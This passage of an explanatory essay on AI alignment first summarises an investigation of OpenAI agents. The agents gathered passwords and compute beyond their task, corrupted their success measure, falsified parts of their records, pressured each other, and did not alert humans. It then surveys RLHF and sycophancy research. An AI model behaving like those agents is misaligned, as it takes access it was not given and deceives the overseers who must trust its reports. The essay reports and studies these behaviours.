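| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
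| Helping other agents | 21 |

Some of this behaviour resembled what Omohundro described in his lecture. Agents collected passwords and computing power that their task did not call for, and treated every barrier as a problem to solve. They knew that the attack was outside their instructions. At least a fifth showed clear interest in falsifying the record of what they had done, and about 7 per cent falsified small parts of it. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

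The main motive of OpenAI's agents fits Omohundro's account less well. They put most of their effort into corrupting their measure of success, while he expected most advanced systems to protect theirs. He did warn that a badly designed chess robot might just raise the number in its register of games won. But this was a side problem in the lecture, and he thought designers could avoid it by giving the robot a goal about the world.

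They were also surprisingly willing to be switched off. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs so that the others could learn from the result. The earlier arithmetic partly explains this, because many agents believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early and so had almost nothing to gain by staying on. One reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was therefore rational. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why an agent with nothing left to gain would make an effort to help unfamiliar agents with different tasks. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had sometimes been trained to work together, which may be a better explanation than anything in the founding texts.

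Some of the agents showed scruples that a sociopath would lack. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the group whether it could use stolen access to email a real researcher, and dropped the plan when a third agent objected that this would be manipulation. But such scruples rarely stopped any of them, and the agents that refused to send the email were probably taking part in the hacking.

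METR's account has limits. Its investigators relied heavily on one of the two models involved in the incident to read the records, and they did not check the classification of motives in detail. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The impossible tasks also left no honest way to succeed, much as Anthropic's office scenario had done by design.

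The agents' messages make it difficult to keep the founding picture by treating the whole group as one agent, even though most members were copies of the same model and wanted much the same thing. Agents argued over who controlled shared files, overwrote one another's work and accidentally impersonated one another, until some began signing their messages. They also pressured reluctant members, one of whom concluded that "we should obey collective". One of the investigators, who called the episode a major warning shot, titled a personal account of it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Testing one model alone in a fictional office cannot show how a thousand copies will behave once they find a way to communicate.

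## Alignment in practice: the chat assistant as first mass use

While MIRI studied how an ideal machine would pursue its goals, other alignment researchers looked for a way to give a machine the right goals. They showed people two examples of a system's behaviour, asked which was better, and trained the system on the answers. This method became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies used to turn language models into chat assistants. By the spring of 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The chat assistant became the first mass use of alignment research, though it looked little like the powerful agent described in the field's founding texts.

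### From backflips to customers' requests

Some goals, such as scrambling an egg, are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), published five years before ChatGPT, Christiano, Leike and colleagues linked this difficulty to Bostrom's worry about machines with the wrong objectives. They tested a solution on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a sentence or two about the task, watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, and chose the better clip in each pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

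In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They hired raters through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies. Raters in an earlier project had liked summaries that the researchers thought poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs to apply the researchers' standards. The raters then agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of a sample of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only imitated examples. Stiennon and colleagues trace part of their method to research on ranking search results, some of which used clicks as feedback.

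The assistant began as a test bed for alignment research. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic argued that researchers could no longer put off alignment work for lack of a capable general-purpose system, because large language models now provided one. They called an AI system aligned if it was "helpful, honest, and harmless", partly because the words were easy to remember. People gave their assistant any task involving text, saw two replies and picked one. If somebody asked for help building a bomb, the assistant should "politely refuse". Askell and colleagues shared the concern that far more capable systems might pose a different kind of problem, but thought a well-behaved assistant was the best place to start.

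OpenAI brought the method to paying customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained largely on requests that customers had typed into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. Nearly half of these requests were for a piece of writing, such as a story, and only 8 per cent were chat. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers. They had passed a screening test that checked, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive material and how often they agreed with the researchers. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about half described themselves as Southeast Asian and three-quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, although over 96 per cent of the data was in English.

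When the contractors ranked answers for training, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed this order for the final tests, and in borderline cases asked themselves which answer they would rather receive from "a customer assistant".

Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and people who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. On tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3. The last stage of training took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later that year, was trained in much the same way.

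### How comparisons become behaviour

RLHF, as OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, goes like this:

1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them.
2. The model gives several answers to each of many prompts, and a person ranks them. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine at a time, and nine answers yield 36 pairs.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score that predicts which of two answers people will prefer.
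4. The language model answers more prompts, and an algorithm adjusts it so that answers with high scores become more likely. A penalty keeps it close to the model from step 1, because the scores are unreliable for text unlike anything people compared.

If rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, then

chance that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If A and B have equal scores, raters are evenly split. If A scores 1 point higher, 73 per cent of raters prefer it, and if A scores 2 points higher, 88 per cent do.

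Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to a brother who never pays it back. Answer A advises against it, answer B says that family comes first, and 73 of 100 raters choose A. Perhaps 46 raters read carefully and all chose A, while the other 54 were in a hurry and chose at random, so 27 of them picked B. Or perhaps all 100 read carefully, and 27 believe that family comes first. In both cases, the reward model learns the same gap of 1 between the two answers' scores. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of InstructGPT's comparisons, so it could seldom tell from the data whether people disagreed.

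Treating disagreement as error made more sense in the Atari experiments, where the game had a true score that a tired contractor might misjudge, than it does for the question about the brother, which has no true score. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answered at random a tenth of the time. On that assumption, 73 votes out of 100 imply a gap of about 1.13 instead of 1, because some of the votes for B count as mistakes.

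The last step can then turn a majority view into the only view that users see. If training continued until it could improve no further,

odds of A against B after training = odds before training × exp((rA − rB) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty in step 4. With even odds at the start and a gap of 1, the results are:

| Strength of the penalty (β) | How often the trained model chooses A over B |
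|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% |
| 0.02 (InstructGPT's setting) | practically always |

Real training stops well short of this limit but pushes in the same direction. Few users would ever read B, even though more than a quarter of the raters wanted it.

Four assumptions came with the assistant: it serves one user, its task is one short exchange, it aims for average approval, and it keeps people safe by refusing requests. The chat format doesn't explain all of these well. Conversations have many turns, so the single exchange probably comes from the earlier work on summaries and the low cost of having people judge one reply. The aim of average approval dates back to the work on Atari games. Chat explains refusal better, because an assistant that can only produce text can do little harm when it refuses. But InstructGPT usually obeyed even harmful instructions, which Ouyang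 and colleagues called perhaps its greatest limitation.

Even treating the user as a single party was a simplification. Ouyang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's customers and the people who use those customers' products may want different things. For example, a customer may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform.

### Agreeing to please

A model that learns from approval may tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98 per cent of the time when a user questioned its correct answers and asked if it was sure. If a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

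To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's training data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply raters chose. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful replies.

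Training can greatly amplify a small bias in raters' preferences. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically that training starts to increase agreement with users if agreeing answers score higher on average than other answers. Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer an answer that endorses a user's mistake, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. If β, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour, is 0.1, a model that agreed half the time before training would agree 88 per cent of the time afterwards. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeing answers, just large enough to prevent the increase. In this example the penalty would be 0.2.

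The newest evidence suggests that raters are less to blame. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human comparisons and distinguished appropriate from inappropriate agreement. In Anthropic's data, people chose the more agreeable reply 36 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 25 per cent, and the rest were ties. The difference was often largest when the user was right. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous models, voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points even when the user had made an invalid moral claim. Raters in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, slightly disfavoured it. The bias therefore seems to depend on who the raters are and what they are asked to do.

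Users' preference for flattery may be harder to guard against than that of paid raters. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more than humans did. In its experiments, the 1,604 participants rated sycophantic replies as better and trusted the sycophantic model more.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers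 thought the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it.

A thumbs-up, like a click, records what pleased someone at that moment. The episode is stronger evidence against rewarding instant approval than against RLHF as a whole, since, according to OpenAI, an existing reward had limited the problem.

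### Safety tests that track capability

Approval is also an awkward measure of safety, because people tend to prefer answers from more capable models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score for chat models, then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, and −100 per cent means the reverse. On each safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

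| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Good replies, as judged by an AI model | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that seek harmful answers | −31% |
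| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks studied largely tracked the models' capability. For comparison, capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. A company could therefore improve its scores on many safety tests just by training a larger model, then present this as progress on safety. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, however.

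A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since users benefit if more capable models repeat fewer myths. But its score then gives little information about whether a particular safety method worked. Some of the correlation comes from the choice of formula. Ren and colleagues compared two standard measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the same questions, one measure had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy and the other only 20 per cent, because the first formula partly counts right answers. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may have changed.

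### From replies to long tasks

Developers have since added other kinds of reward. OpenAI's 2025 list included whether an answer was correct, safe, liked by users and consistent with the company's Model Spec, a written statement of how its models should behave. Anthropic trains its models on a similar document called a constitution. Some rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, need no rater. In 2021, Askell and colleagues had found that learning from preferences beat imitation for qualities that come in degrees, such as how good a summary is, but made little difference for pass-or-fail questions, such as whether code works.

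Today, another AI model often judges whether a model's answers follow written principles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading rules, then used those rules to train a small model. Rules that stressed these values led to about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that played them down. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to cause trouble, so the usual effect may be smaller.

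Head-to-head comparison has also continued through the shift from human to AI judges. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training with AI feedback but still measures progress by chess-style ratings from contests between models' replies. The developers checked the predicted results against people's choices.

Training on single exchanges has lasted less well. A model that is rewarded after one reply gets no credit for asking a question that would have helped three messages later. Developers now train models on longer tasks with simulated users, who can give feedback and change their minds. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a version that presented each task in a single turn did worse at working with users over several turns. But *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that training on longer conversations consistently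 matched or beat single-reply training only if the simulated user was sufficiently human-like. Beam's developers used simulated customers who held back information, and the model then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations until the developers penalised it.

Refusal is a less reliable safeguard for an agent, which can send an email or delete a file without writing anything objectionable. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested models on 2,304 prompts and found that they sometimes refused a request in chat but carried it out when they had a suitable tool. In the worst cases, this happened with up to 66 per cent of the requests they had refused in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that training on written refusals alone made three models less likely to use a tool for harmful requests, by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, but the results for other models were inconclusive.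 *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which described an early Anthropic assistant, had raised a similar concern that its techniques might make models aligned only "on the surface".

Claude 4's chat-based safety training left such a gap. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this kind of training had been enough while people used Anthropic's models mainly for conversation. When they selected training examples for scenarios like the blackmail test, the RLHF reward model produced worse selections than a separate AI judge. They think the reward model was poor at evaluating how an agent should behave in those scenarios. In another experiment, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour as an agent improved faster. They conclude that developers can't assume standard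 RLHF data will carry over to new uses as well as it once did. Training on chat can still help agents, though, as their conversations about ethical dilemmas did.

Tests have changed along with training. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a shift from judging isolated responses to judging whole interactions, including one test in which the agent and the user both act on the same system. Lynch and colleagues also use simulated workplaces to test what a model does, regardless of how polite its messages are.

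### Whose approval counts

Average approval has been harder to replace. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that nobody can train a system that matches everyone's preferences. They suggested giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text affects that group most. Suppose 73 raters prefer one version of such a text, and the 27 who prefer the other belong to the group. If each of the 27 votes counted three times, their version would win by 81 to 73. Someone still has to choose that weight, because statistics can't determine it, just as it can't determine which measure of fairness a court should use.

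They also proposed training models that can adopt the preferences of particular groups. People who put family first could then use a model whose advice about the brother reflects that priority. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that such a model might still affect people outside the group, and that somebody would have to decide which groups to represent and how people could opt out.

After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said a single default could not suit 500 million people from every culture. It planned to let users choose among several personalities and to look for ways to collect "broader, democratic feedback" on the default. Community Alignment instead gathers comparisons from several countries to study diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think more representative raters might also reward flattery less.

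But fitting a model to each user could make sycophancy worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. If a user who puts family first asks about lending money to a brother, the model can reasonably take that value into account, but it shouldn't agree that the brother is bound to repay the loan this time. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked the response for what it said about values or for what it said about facts. The study's grading scheme separates the two kinds of claim, so researchers can test for the difference.
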